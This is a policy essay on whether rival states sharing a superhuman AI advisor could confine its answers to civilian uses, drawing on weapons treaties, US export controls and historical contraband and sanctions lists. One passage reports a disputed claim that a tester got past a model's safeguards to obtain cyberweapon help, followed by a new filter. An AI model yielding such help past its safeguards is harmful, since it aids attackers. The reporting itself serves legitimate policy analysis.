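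A working group has been trying again to strengthen the treaty, and verification is one of its seven subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress in August 2026 on a body to review new science, but deep disagreement over controls on transferring biological materials and knowledge. The group then had five days of negotiation left before a review conference in 2027. On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the group that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

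### Applying the criterion to questions

A general purpose criterion for the shared advisor might allow members to ask questions for any purpose that isn't military, as long as the type of question and the detail requested fit the purpose they state. It would cover questions nobody has thought of yet, just as the chemical treaty covers unforeseen chemicals, and members would have to explain why they are asking.

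A question has a type but no quantity, and the closest substitute for quantity is probably detail. If a transport ministry asks for a better bus battery (Q2), the board would expect it to care about price, charging time and fire safety. A request for silent cooling and a casing that survives at a depth of 300 metres would not fit the ministry's stated purpose, just as 50 tonnes of sarin would not fit a purpose the treaty permits.

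| | Purpose the member might state | Detail that fits | Detail that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: a better warhead | None that is civilian | None | Any |
| Q5: faster factoring | Checking whether its own encryption is safe | Which key lengths will fail, and roughly when | A working program, tuned to the keys a rival uses |
| Q6: rapid vaccination | Protecting the public | Doses, staff and the order of vaccination | Which changes to the virus would defeat the vaccine |

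Q1 is like a Schedule 1 chemical, because its type alone settles the matter. The criterion also handles Q6 well without changes. Vaccination is the clearest example of a "prophylactic" purpose, and a health ministry can get everything it needs without learning how to alter the virus. If the ministry does ask which alterations would defeat the vaccine, perhaps to prepare a second one, the board faces the dispute over defensive research again, because it can't see any difference between the defender's question and the attacker's. Some institutions that oversee risky biology weigh the expected results of such work instead of its purpose.

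The criterion is of some use for Q5. A government that wants to protect its own secrets needs to know when to change its encryption, and a short warning would be enough for that. If it insists on the full method, it is asking for more than its stated purpose requires. But a university could ask for the full method because its mathematicians want to understand it. Research is a peaceful purpose that does require the full method, so the board would have to allow the question, and the country's codebreakers could then read the answer.

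The board could also consider a member's earlier questions and its facilities. Earlier questions may make a new one look odd, but a later question that reveals the purpose of an earlier one comes too late to stop the earlier answer. A country with no bus factories has less reason to ask about bus batteries. Checking facilities would rarely help with the large members, which have factories, universities, navies and codebreakers, and so could have nearly any purpose.

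Someone asking a question can leave out all of this evidence and lose very little, unlike the state in the sarin example. A state that cuts its sarin from 50 tonnes to a few grams to look innocent no longer has an arsenal. But a navy that leaves the depth of 300 metres out of its question still gets an excellent battery, and its own engineers can design the casing. In this respect questions are more like germs than chemicals, and governments have not managed to agree on how to check for germs.

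### Can a rule be sound if nobody can check it?

Defenders of purpose rules can point out that ordinary criminal law has many of them. Whether a killing was murder or an accident can depend on what the killer intended. Courts infer intention from what people did, and they sometimes get it wrong. Some culprits are never found. Murder can still be defined. Likewise, a rule against keeping sarin in order to kill people is just as clear when a hidden store goes undiscovered.

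A rule can also do some good without inspectors. It gives a ministry's lawyers a reason to refuse an order and keeps a government from excusing its actions as legal. No state now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and by 2023 the members of the chemical treaty had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Robinson told the British Parliament in *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson* that nobody ever meant the two treaties to work as safeguards on their own. On this view, the lack of verification in biology is a reason to add other protections rather than an objection to the definition.

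This is a good defence of the treaties, but it doesn't carry over well to a shared advisor. Criminal courts act after the event and can compel witnesses, whereas the advisor's members would have to decide before the answer went out and couldn't summon a rival's officials. Jakob describes how Britain, on behalf of 45 states, formally asked Russia in October 2021 to explain the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent. Russia, which denied responsibility, replied with its own questions, and each side found the other's answers insufficient. In that case there was at least a victim, and laboratories had analysed his blood.

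The treaties also benefit from widespread horror of chemical and biological weapons. An official who learns that her ministry is secretly making nerve agent may well be appalled enough to report it. She is unlikely to be appalled if a transport ministry passes a battery design to the navy, and may even think it her duty to help.

A further difficulty with the definition itself is that governments often want something for both civilian and military reasons. If a country holds 100 tonnes of a toxic chemical and its industry can use only 60, the criterion permits the 60 and prohibits the other 40. An answer about batteries cannot be divided in this way, because the bus company and the navy would both use all of it. The board would have to decide whether any military purpose is enough to forbid a question, which would rule out most of Q2 to Q5, or whether a genuine civilian purpose is enough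 to permit it, which would allow nearly all of them.

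## Export controls on knowledge and advice

Export control is the largest working attempt to sort knowledge into military and civilian. In the United States, two government departments license what Americans may send or tell foreigners, including drawings, instructions and spoken advice. Officials who apply these rules usually begin with lists of items and ask which item the information is about. The question that causes so much trouble for purpose rules, why somebody wants the information, comes later, if at all.

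The American rules, however, have a different aim from a civilian-only rule. They keep military knowledge from foreigners, especially rivals, but leave the American armed forces free to use it. They are therefore good evidence of how well officials can recognise military knowledge, but weaker evidence of how rival governments could share an advisor.

### Two lists and the information attached to them

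The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other "defence articles" on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods. The EAR's Commerce Control List names the dual-use and less sensitive military items that need a licence for some or all destinations. An exporter checks the Munitions List first and turns to the Commerce list only if the item isn't there.

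Each set of rules covers information about items as well as the items themselves. *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines "technical data" under ITAR to include information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article. This covers blueprints and instructions but not general descriptions of what a weapon does. The equivalent term in the EAR is "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use an item.

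Most EAR entries cover only the technology "required" for the listed item, which is the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. For example, the Commerce list includes rechargeable cells that store more than 350 watt-hours per kilogram. Suppose that steps A, B and C of a production process yield a cell with 340 watt-hours per kilogram, and that adding steps D and E raises this to 360. An engineer may explain A, B and C freely, but D and E are "required" and may need a licence. (The regulations explain the term with a similar example about an imaginary product.)

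This settles the battery question (Q2) the same way for a bus and a submarine. But the number needs revising as ordinary batteries improve. The battery in a superhuman advisor's best answer would presumably exceed it, so the bus company would lose the most valuable part of the advice.

Both sets of rules use a test called "specially designed" for parts. The test covers a part made for use in a listed item but exempts it under certain conditions. The part is exempt, for example, if an ordinary product already in production uses an equivalent part, or if documents from the time of development show that the maker designed it for both listed and unlisted products. A pump designed only for tanks may therefore need a licence, while one designed for tractors as well is exempt.

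American officials treat a genuine civilian purpose as decisive for parts, and a board might do the same for a battery that served both buses and submarines. The officials can check that purpose because a manufacturer has years of design papers, but a ministry would have none for a question it had just thought of.

Information can also count as exported without leaving the country. Under the rule on "deemed exports", an American company that reveals controlled technology to a foreign national in its laboratory has exported it to that person's country. The Commerce Department looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the State Department counts every country where the person has ever been a citizen. If the company reveals the technology to an engineer born in Iran who became a Canadian citizen and works in Texas on a temporary visa, Commerce treats this as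 an export to Canada, and State treats it as an export to both Canada and Iran.

### Advice built from public information

The closest legal counterpart to an advisor's answer is a "defence service", which is help given to a foreign person. eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* covers handing over technical data and giving assistance, including training, with designing, making, repairing or using defence articles. It also covers military training of foreign units and forces, which can take the form of correspondence courses, publications or "military advice".

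Help can be a defence service even if it contains no secrets. The State Department's *ITAR Part 124* requires approval even when the American discloses no technical data, and gives the example of relying entirely on public-domain information. The current regulations keep this clause. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns faculty that the rule covers even the published results of fundamental research if faculty use them to train or aid a foreign military unit.

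Suppose a retired American gunner teaches a foreign artillery unit from manuals that anyone can buy. He shows the officers which pages matter, corrects their mistakes and adapts the methods to their guns. A superhuman advisor would do the same for every subject, and much of its value to an army might come from facts that were already public. A rule that controlled only secret information would not cover such help, so the drafters of a civilian-only rule would do well to borrow the idea of a defence service.

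They would also inherit its limits. Assistance is a defence service only if it concerns a defence article or trains foreign forces, so advising a finance ministry on growth does not count, even if the growth later pays for warships. In 2024 the State Department found gaps when it reviewed ITAR for uncontrolled activities that provide "a critical military or intelligence advantage" (State Department, 2024). It proposed adding "consulting" to the definition (National Law Review, 2024) and listing certain military, cyber and intelligence services. The text in force in June 2026 included none of these changes.

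In 2011, the department proposed narrowing the first part of the definition to exclude help based only on public information, but it never adopted that change either. Within 13 years, its officials had found the definition both too broad and too narrow. Both criticisms seem fair, because a rule on "assistance" can cover a trivial conversation about a rifle but not a brilliant plan for an intelligence service.

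### What the exporter knows

"End-use" controls depend on the buyer's purpose. A product on neither list usually needs no licence, but the exporter must get one if she knows that the buyer will use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for certain missiles. For some countries, including China, similar rules cover military uses of certain goods. Commerce also requires Americans to get a licence to perform a service that they know may assist such weapons programmes, even if they transfer no listed item.

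"Knowledge" here includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials may infer this awareness if a seller chooses to ignore the signs. BIS publishes examples of these signs, which it calls red flags, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers.

This standard is easier to enforce than a rule about the buyer's intentions, because prosecutors have to show only what the seller knew or avoided learning. But a buyer who deceives the seller skilfully still gets the goods, and the seller has broken no rule.

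The standard would also have the odd effect of restricting an advisor more the better it could predict who would see its answers. A human engineer who helps a foreign bus company may have no idea that the navy will see the design. A superhuman advisor would know how the country's ministries share research, and might put the chance at 90%. If the rule forbade answers that would probably reach an army, the advisor would have to refuse large states almost everything useful.

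### Why published research is free

The exclusions from export control are as important as the control lists. ITAR excludes information in the public domain and general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. The EAR have similar exclusions for published information and material taught in courses, and for "fundamental research", whose results the researchers intend to publish.

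The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) adds two qualifications. Controlled technology that a company gives to researchers as an input stays controlled, and a result that researchers or their sponsors decide to keep proprietary becomes subject to the EAR if it otherwise falls within the regulations' scope. A company can therefore change a discovery's legal status by deciding not to publish it, even though that decision makes the discovery no more useful to an army.

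The principle dates from the early 1980s, when American officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel, led by the physicist Dale Corson, concluded in 1982 that open research accounted for very little of the technology lost. It recommended restricting university research only where several conditions held at once, including a short path from basic science to application and a significant near-term military benefit to the Soviet Union.

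President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, said that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify research if national security required control. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared among scientists. This excluded proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results are ordinarily kept private.

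The definition thus depends on openness and the stage of research, not on military usefulness. A mathematician who posts a faster way to factor large numbers (Q5) online needs no export licence, even though signals intelligence agencies will read it, while an unpublished manual for repairing a pump on an old warship may need one. This is a poor way to separate military from civilian knowledge, but a sensible way to decide where control can work. Requiring a licence to tell rivals about published science would achieve little because they can already read it, whereas industrial know-how is often harder to acquire than the science behind it.

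A shared advisor would weaken that second reason. The exclusion for taught principles is safe as long as a person who knows the physics of fluids still needs years of engineering to build a quiet submarine. An advisor that could work out the engineering from the textbook would make those principles more valuable. Its answers would also be new, so the members would have to decide whether to publish each one. Publishing the answer to Q5, for instance, would give the method to thieves as well as members.

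### A professor's drone and a student's code

The conviction of J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, shows that export controls can apply even to sharing research within a university. Roth worked on a US Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to change the flow of air over a wing. He gave graduate students from China and Iran access to the project's data and took project documents on a trip to China, despite warnings from the university's export control officer.

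A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected his arguments that the data were not on the Munitions List and that the government had to prove he knew they were. The court held that the government only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

Sharing the data was an offence because they came from a contract to develop a military drone. Plasma physics itself was not the offence, since Roth had published on it for years and smoother airflow is also useful to airlines. Prosecutors could show the jury the contract and the warnings. If an aviation ministry asked a shared advisor about airflow over small wings, the board would have no such evidence.

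Daniel Bernstein's case began with a question to officials. Exporters who do not know whether State or Commerce controls an item can ask State for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination, which State makes after consulting other departments. If State has not decided after 45 days, they can ask for faster treatment, and they can appeal within the department.

In 1992 Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, his encryption method. The State Department replied that it was on the Munitions List, a list of weapons. The next year he asked separately about his academic paper, two pieces of source code and two sets of explanations, and the department said that the list covered all of them. In 1995, almost two years later and after Bernstein had sued, the department announced that it had meant only the code.

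In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, the district court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. In 1999 a panel of the appeals court agreed, two to one, that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

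At the end of 1996, the government moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Within about eight years, code like Bernstein's went from a munition to something people could usually publish after notifying the government. The mathematics had not changed, but banks and online shops now needed encryption, and foreign programmers could supply it. Officials classified the code by weighing its uses at the time. A board that did the same for a shared advisor could make reasonable decisions, but the members could not predict them from the question alone.

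### Is an AI model's answer an export?

The United States first tried to control the models themselves in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an entry for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to the Commerce list. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the entry covered certain closed models and left out models whose weights developers had published, as the older exclusion for public information did. This exclusion makes practical sense because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). But a published model can be just as useful to an army as a closed one.

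The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. BIS had never enforced it, and formally removed the entry for model weights in November 2026. According to Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), it is still unclear whether weights count as speech, as Bernstein's code did.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department went much further. It ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the order was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

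The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says that the department had regularly used such letters for chip sales to particular customers in China, but never so broadly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter applied that rule to foreigners from every country and did not name any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

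The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained help that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. Fable came back with a new safety filter that Commerce's AI laboratory had tested, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The dispute thus ended with a change in what the model would answer, without anyone having to screen its users by nationality.

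It also left open what, if anything, a company exports when a foreigner asks its model a question. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous outputs, and on all access to it. Weights are the easiest case, but they stay on the company's servers when someone uses the model over the internet.

Access is the hardest to fit into the rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review argues that a user who sees only answers has not received the model. BIS has said that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers, a technique called distillation. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can, with difficulty,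 recover source code from it. Harvard Law Review's argument is therefore stronger. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap too, since in January 2026 it voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). The bill was still before Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

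The theory about outputs is the most useful for a shared advisor because a board could let every member use the advisor and still withhold individual answers. If "technology" means information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, an answer containing steps D and E of the battery process could qualify as technology, whoever or whatever wrote it. Harvard Law Review objects that Commerce's letter named whole models and not particular answers. This is a good objection to the letter, but it doesn't refute the theory.

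Somebody would have to classify each answer before releasing it, though, and strict classification has drawbacks. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be making it more likely. This might happen if a company needed a licence to show a foreign specialist the dangerous answers that its safeguards should block.

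In October 2026, China published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that installing a restricted model abroad would be a technology export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface would not. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would also be exempt.

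BIS's usual view of cloud services is closer to this than to the June order. The Chinese draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, but only restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. Defenders and attackers both start by looking for those flaws, and defensive research on germs has a similar overlap with offensive work.

### Chips as a substitute for judging answers

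American officials have found chips easier to control than AI's answers. On 19 November 2026, BIS introduced a licence requirement for exporters who have "knowledge" that their advanced chips are bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau, China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

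*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) gives a military justification, which is that companies with that much computing power could train and run models that help develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. Officials count the chips and check where the customer is headquartered, but they do not have to find out what a particular company computes. The rule is therefore largely a combination of a quantity rule and an asker rule.

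The requirement makes one exception based on purpose. It leaves out "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use to suggest products, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. That is probably true of the software, but the customer could also use the chips for other work, so somebody would still have to check how they were used.

Restrictions on access to chips can't separate civilian from military questions to a shared advisor, because all the members would use the same chips. They also can't limit a rival's military power without limiting its economic power. Cremean (2026) observes that rivals can use American AI to advance both. A company that can't rent chips for a weapons model can't rent them for a medical model either.

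### The six questions under American rules

Suppose a foreign civilian ministry asked an American expert each of the six questions. The expert would have to follow the current rules in answering.

| | Does the expert need a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q1: a better warhead | Yes, and would not get one | Nuclear weapons are on the Munitions List, and a separate law keeps their design secret |
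| Q2: a better battery | For some of the answer | The Commerce list covers what is "required" to pass the energy limit |
| Q3: faster national growth | No | Economic policy is not technology for a listed item |
| Q4: another member's lowest offer | No | No weapon or foreign force is involved |
| Q5: faster factoring | Not for published mathematics; probably for an unpublished code-breaking program | The rules exclude published work, and the Commerce list includes code-breaking tools |
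| Q6: rapid vaccination | No, for doses, staff and schedules | Only some dangerous strains and the technology for them are on the list |

If a navy asked Q2 about its submarines, the expert would also be providing a defence service, because a submarine is a defence article. She would need the State Department's approval even if she used only public information about batteries.

Verdicts are clearest where the list contains a number, as with the battery. But the board has to judge the answer, and from the question alone it cannot tell whether the resulting cell will store 340 or 360 watt-hours per kilogram. The advisor would have to write its answer first and withhold it while someone compared it with the list. This is technically easy and would be better than judging the question alone. The members would have to keep the draft from their own officials during the check. Verdicts that depend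 on words such as "assistance" and "knowledge" are much less certain, and even the department that wrote the rules misclassified Bernstein's paper.

Rivals could agree on whether a cell exceeds a limit, but only after agreeing on the limit. They could not adopt the American concept of a foreign person, since every member is foreign to the others. The rule on defence services would need to cover help to any member's armed forces, including those of the country hosting the advisor's computers.

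A board can most easily check an answer's content and whether the method is already public. It can compare the answer with a list and find out whether a journal has printed the method, but it can't see whether a transport ministry is asking on behalf of the navy. American officials can at least delay a licence for weeks while they investigate a buyer, and can prosecute the seller afterwards.

Export controls are a poor fit for a civilian-only rule. They would stop Q1 and allow most of Q6, but they would also withhold the best battery from a bus company and allow Q3 and Q4, which might do more for a country's power than any item on the control lists. American officials have never tried to license general economic advice to foreigners. They can leave it unlicensed because ordinary advice on growth seldom changes the balance of power between two countries, but advice from a superhuman AI may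 do so more often.

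## Committees that sorted civilian goods from military ones

The United States can revise its export control lists on its own, but countries sharing an AI advisor would have to agree on theirs, and some of them would be rivals. Governments have written joint lists of militarily useful goods to control ships' cargo in wartime, trade with the Soviet bloc and exports to Iraq under UN sanctions. They usually agreed on a list, but it seldom stayed the same once they were at war or deeply distrusted the buyer.

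### Cotton and rubber in the Declaration of London

A country at war could stop neutral ships and seize contraband, meaning goods that would help its enemy fight. Navies and merchants had long disagreed about which goods counted. Ten naval powers met in London in December 1908 to settle this and other questions. Two months later they produced the Declaration of London, formally the *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (1909), which contained three lists of goods.

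| List | Examples | When a navy could seize the goods |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute contraband | Guns, armour plate, warships, pack animals fit for war | If they were going to enemy territory or forces |
| Conditional contraband | Food, fuel, railway equipment, aircraft, barbed wire | If they were going to the enemy's armed forces or, in most cases, its government |
| Free list | Raw cotton, rubber, metal ores, fertiliser, farm machinery, feathers | Never |

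Conditional contraband was the hard category, because a naval officer who stopped a cargo of flour couldn't tell whether soldiers would eat it. Under the Declaration, he could presume a military destination if the papers named an enemy authority, a contractor known to supply the enemy, or a fortified place. Otherwise he had to presume the cargo was innocent. Evidence could overturn either presumption. He also generally had to let conditional contraband pass if the ship was going to unload it in a neutral port, even if a train might then take it to the enemy's army.

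The Spectator (1909) called the lists "an infinite boon for shippers", who would now know what was contraband. It also pointed out that the free list included nearly all the raw materials of the great British industries. A separate article already protected goods with no use in war, so the free list mattered only for goods that might have one. It included rubber, which armies needed for tyres, and cotton and nitrates, which explosives factories needed. The negotiators probably put these goods on the list because trading nations wanted to keep trading them.

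The Declaration never came into force, because not all the governments ratified it. When war broke out in 1914, Britain and France announced they would follow it with modifications but rejected its lists of contraband and free goods, according to *Nelson's history of the war*. They also began to seize conditional contraband bound for neutral ports if, for instance, the papers did not show who would receive it.

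Britain declared rubber and some iron ores contraband that autumn. Cotton was used to make the propellant in shells, but Britain left it off the list until August 1915, partly to avoid angering American growers. In April 1916 it merged absolute and conditional contraband into a single list. It said that the German government had taken control of nearly all the conditional goods, and that so many German civilians were working for the war that nobody could separate them from the armed forces. Britain and France gave up the Declaration altogether in July.

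Total war explains the merger of 1916 better than it explains the decisions of 1914, when neither side had yet reorganised its economy for a long war. In 1909 the negotiators did not know whether their countries would be fighting or neutral in the next war, so each had a reason to protect trade. By August 1914 Britain knew it was fighting and had the stronger navy. The members of a shared advisor would also write their list before knowing which answers they would most want to deny one another, and they might abandon it once they knew.

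### CoCom and its successor

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris. It had separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. Decisions had to be unanimous, and each government enforced them at home.

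The lists grew during the Korean War. The members cut them in 1954 and 1958, mainly because Western European governments wanted more trade. For several years the members also kept a longer list for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, after arguing that China could get the same goods through the Soviet Union.

Much of the disagreement was about which goods counted as "strategic". American officials often wanted to withhold anything that would strengthen the Soviet economy, whereas the Europeans generally wanted to control only goods with a fairly direct military use. The worst dispute took place outside the committee in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The pipeline was civilian, but the gas would earn the Soviet Union foreign currency. The allies refused to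 cooperate, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months.

CoCom did better where an entry set a measurable limit, although sellers could lie about the product. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines with Norwegian computer controls. CoCom prohibited machines that could move along more than two axes at once, so the sellers described theirs as simpler models. American officials believed the machines helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. No one could deceive a board in quite this way about an advisor's answer, because the board could read the answer itself.

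The members shortened the industrial list again as the Soviet bloc collapsed. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and agreed on one in December 1995. The nuclear list went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a narrower list of dual-use goods replaced the industrial one.

The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members, including Russia and the United States. They change the lists by consensus, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. At their meeting in December 2025, they revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others. They also deleted some temperature sensors and underwater lights, which they now considered to have "no military significance", according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

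Russia vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar regime's control list. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states and the European Union have adopted controls on such items without waiting for the whole group. The EU's 2025 update, for instance, covered quantum computers. The United States and its allies had already discussed continuing without Russia, in what WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) calls a "Wassenaar minus one" coalition. The members scheduled their next plenary for December 2026.

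So rivals can still maintain a list they inherited, and even agree to remove items from it. They have more trouble adding new technology, which many of a superhuman AI's most valuable answers would presumably be about.

### Iraq's contracts on hold

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, and kept them after the war to stop Iraq from rebuilding its weapons. From 1996, the oil-for-food programme allowed Iraq to sell oil and spend much of the money on civilian goods. A committee of representatives from the council's 15 members reviewed most of the contracts, and any member could put a contract on hold.

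GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a study by the US Congress's auditors, attributes about 90% of the holds to the United States. About 60 American officials examined the contracts for anything the Iraqi military might use. Few other members looked closely, so the American share partly reflects how much of the reviewing the United States did. The value of contracts on hold rose from $3.93 billion in early September 2001, according to the United Nations' *Weekly update* (2001), to over $5.4 billion by late June 2002. The United Nations' *Weekly Update* (2002) noted that in February 2002 the committee had still not decided on 582 contracts whose suppliers had answered its questions more than 60 days earlier.

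Water and sanitation had the largest share of its contracts on hold, at 31% by value in September 2001. One hold, on water trucks worth $34 million, was pending details of the trucks' materials and how much weight they could bear. In *Cool War* (2003), a fierce attack on American policy, the philosopher Joy Gordon reports that the United States blocked some water tankers because they might carry chemical weapons, although the UN's own weapons inspectors had no objection to them. The United States also blocked plywood, glue and glass as "inputs to industry" that might help to rebuild the army, according to an opinion article from Common Dreams (2010), but that reasoning would make almost everything a modern economy uses military.

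Chlorine was relatively easy to approve, even though it had been used as a weapon. Iraq needed it to purify water. Deliveries were regular, and Gordon writes that UN staff tracked every canister from the contract to the disposal of the empty container. The committee did not have to decide whether chlorine was civilian, because observers could see where it went.

Vaccines caused trouble when that kind of checking stopped. A British minister told Parliament that diphtheria and yellow fever vaccines were on a UN list of goods that might help a weapons programme (Hansard (1999)). Iraq could import them if inspectors monitored their use, but the inspectors had left in December 1998. In January 2000, another minister said that the committee had no objection to Iraq importing 15 bulls but wanted more information about vaccines in the same application (Hansard (2000)).

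France told the Security Council in March 2001 that the holds on vaccines for Iraq were "incomprehensible". The American envoy replied that his country had blocked only two vaccine contracts. He said some vaccines could be used in connection with biological weapons, but gave no details (Reuters' *UN Wants Civilian Imports to Iraq* (2001)). Gordon says the worry was that Iraq might extract weakened germs from the vaccines and grow a deadly strain, which European specialists considered impossible. In June the committee approved four vaccine contracts on condition that UN observers closely monitor how the vaccines were used, according to UN News' *Iraq*.

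Diplomatic bargaining also affected these decisions. Lynch (2001) reported in *Trade Deal Won Chinese Support of* that the United States released more than $80 million of Chinese contracts in June 2001 while it was seeking China's vote on new sanctions. The contracts included mobile telephone equipment from Huawei, a company the Pentagon had accused of helping Iraq improve its air defences, and the equipment was presumably still as useful to an army as it had been before the release.

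The holds also kept less out of Iraq than their value suggests. The head of the UN programme told the council in *Statement by Benon V. Sevan* (2002) that Baghdad's shops already sold many of the items on hold, including computers. GAO estimated that Iraq had earned $6.6 billion since 1997 from smuggling and illegal surcharges, money it could spend outside UN control.

### The Goods Review List

On 14 May 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted a Goods Review List, after months of negotiation in which American and Russian diplomats settled the details (Wagner, *UN Security Council Overhauls Iraqi Sanctions Regime*, 2002). MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* describes the list as a 332-page checklist. Iraq, which had previously needed specific permission to import anything, could now import any civilian good that was not on the list.

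UN staff registered each contract, and weapons experts compared its contents with the list. If they found no listed items, the staff approved the contract without sending it to the committee. If they found a listed item, the committee considered that item and the supplier could deliver the rest, so a question about vaccines would no longer have delayed the bulls.

The experts then reviewed 1,860 contracts that council members had put on hold. Of these, 969, or 52%, contained no item on the list that the members themselves had written, according to the UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003). These 969 contracts, worth over $1.6 billion, included medicines, water-treatment equipment, generators and pumps. Some may have included goods that American officials still considered dangerous but left off the list as a compromise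 with Russia. That is probably not true of most of the medicines.

Some delays remained under the new procedure. At the end of 2002 the experts still had questions about 753 of the old contracts, worth almost $2.6 billion. But only 4.2% of all the contracts they had processed by then contained a listed item, most often a heavy vehicle. The committee had finished with 74 of these and denied or rejected 53. It was still strict, but it now spent its time on a small number of doubtful goods.

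The list began to grow within eight months. MEES's *Security Council Votes To Increase Dual-Use Items On GRL* (2003) reported that the council added more than 50 items in late December 2002, less than three months before the American-led invasion. One was concentrated atropine, which hospitals use. It also treats nerve-gas poisoning, so an army might want it before using nerve gas itself. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1454* (2002) also ordered work on normal rates of consumption, so that officials could identify orders larger than Iraq's civilians needed.

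Russia and Syria abstained. Russia thought the limits on heavy trucks, which it sold to Iraq, would disrupt the distribution of food (Arms Control Association's *Oil-for-Food Extended, Goods Review List Revised*). Syria complained that it had not had time to study such a technical document, according to Dawn's *Moscow opposes expansion of sanctions*. The council ended the civilian sanctions in May 2003, after the invasion, so the list was tested for less than a year.

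### Defaults, vetoes and advice

In all these bodies, much depended on what happened to unlisted goods and on what a single member could block.

| | Goods not on the list | What one member could block |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom | No joint control | Changes to the list, and exceptions for listed goods |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No joint control | Changes to the list |
| Iraq committee before mid-2002 | Forbidden without approval | Almost any contract |
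| Iraq committee afterwards | Approved by UN staff | Listed goods |

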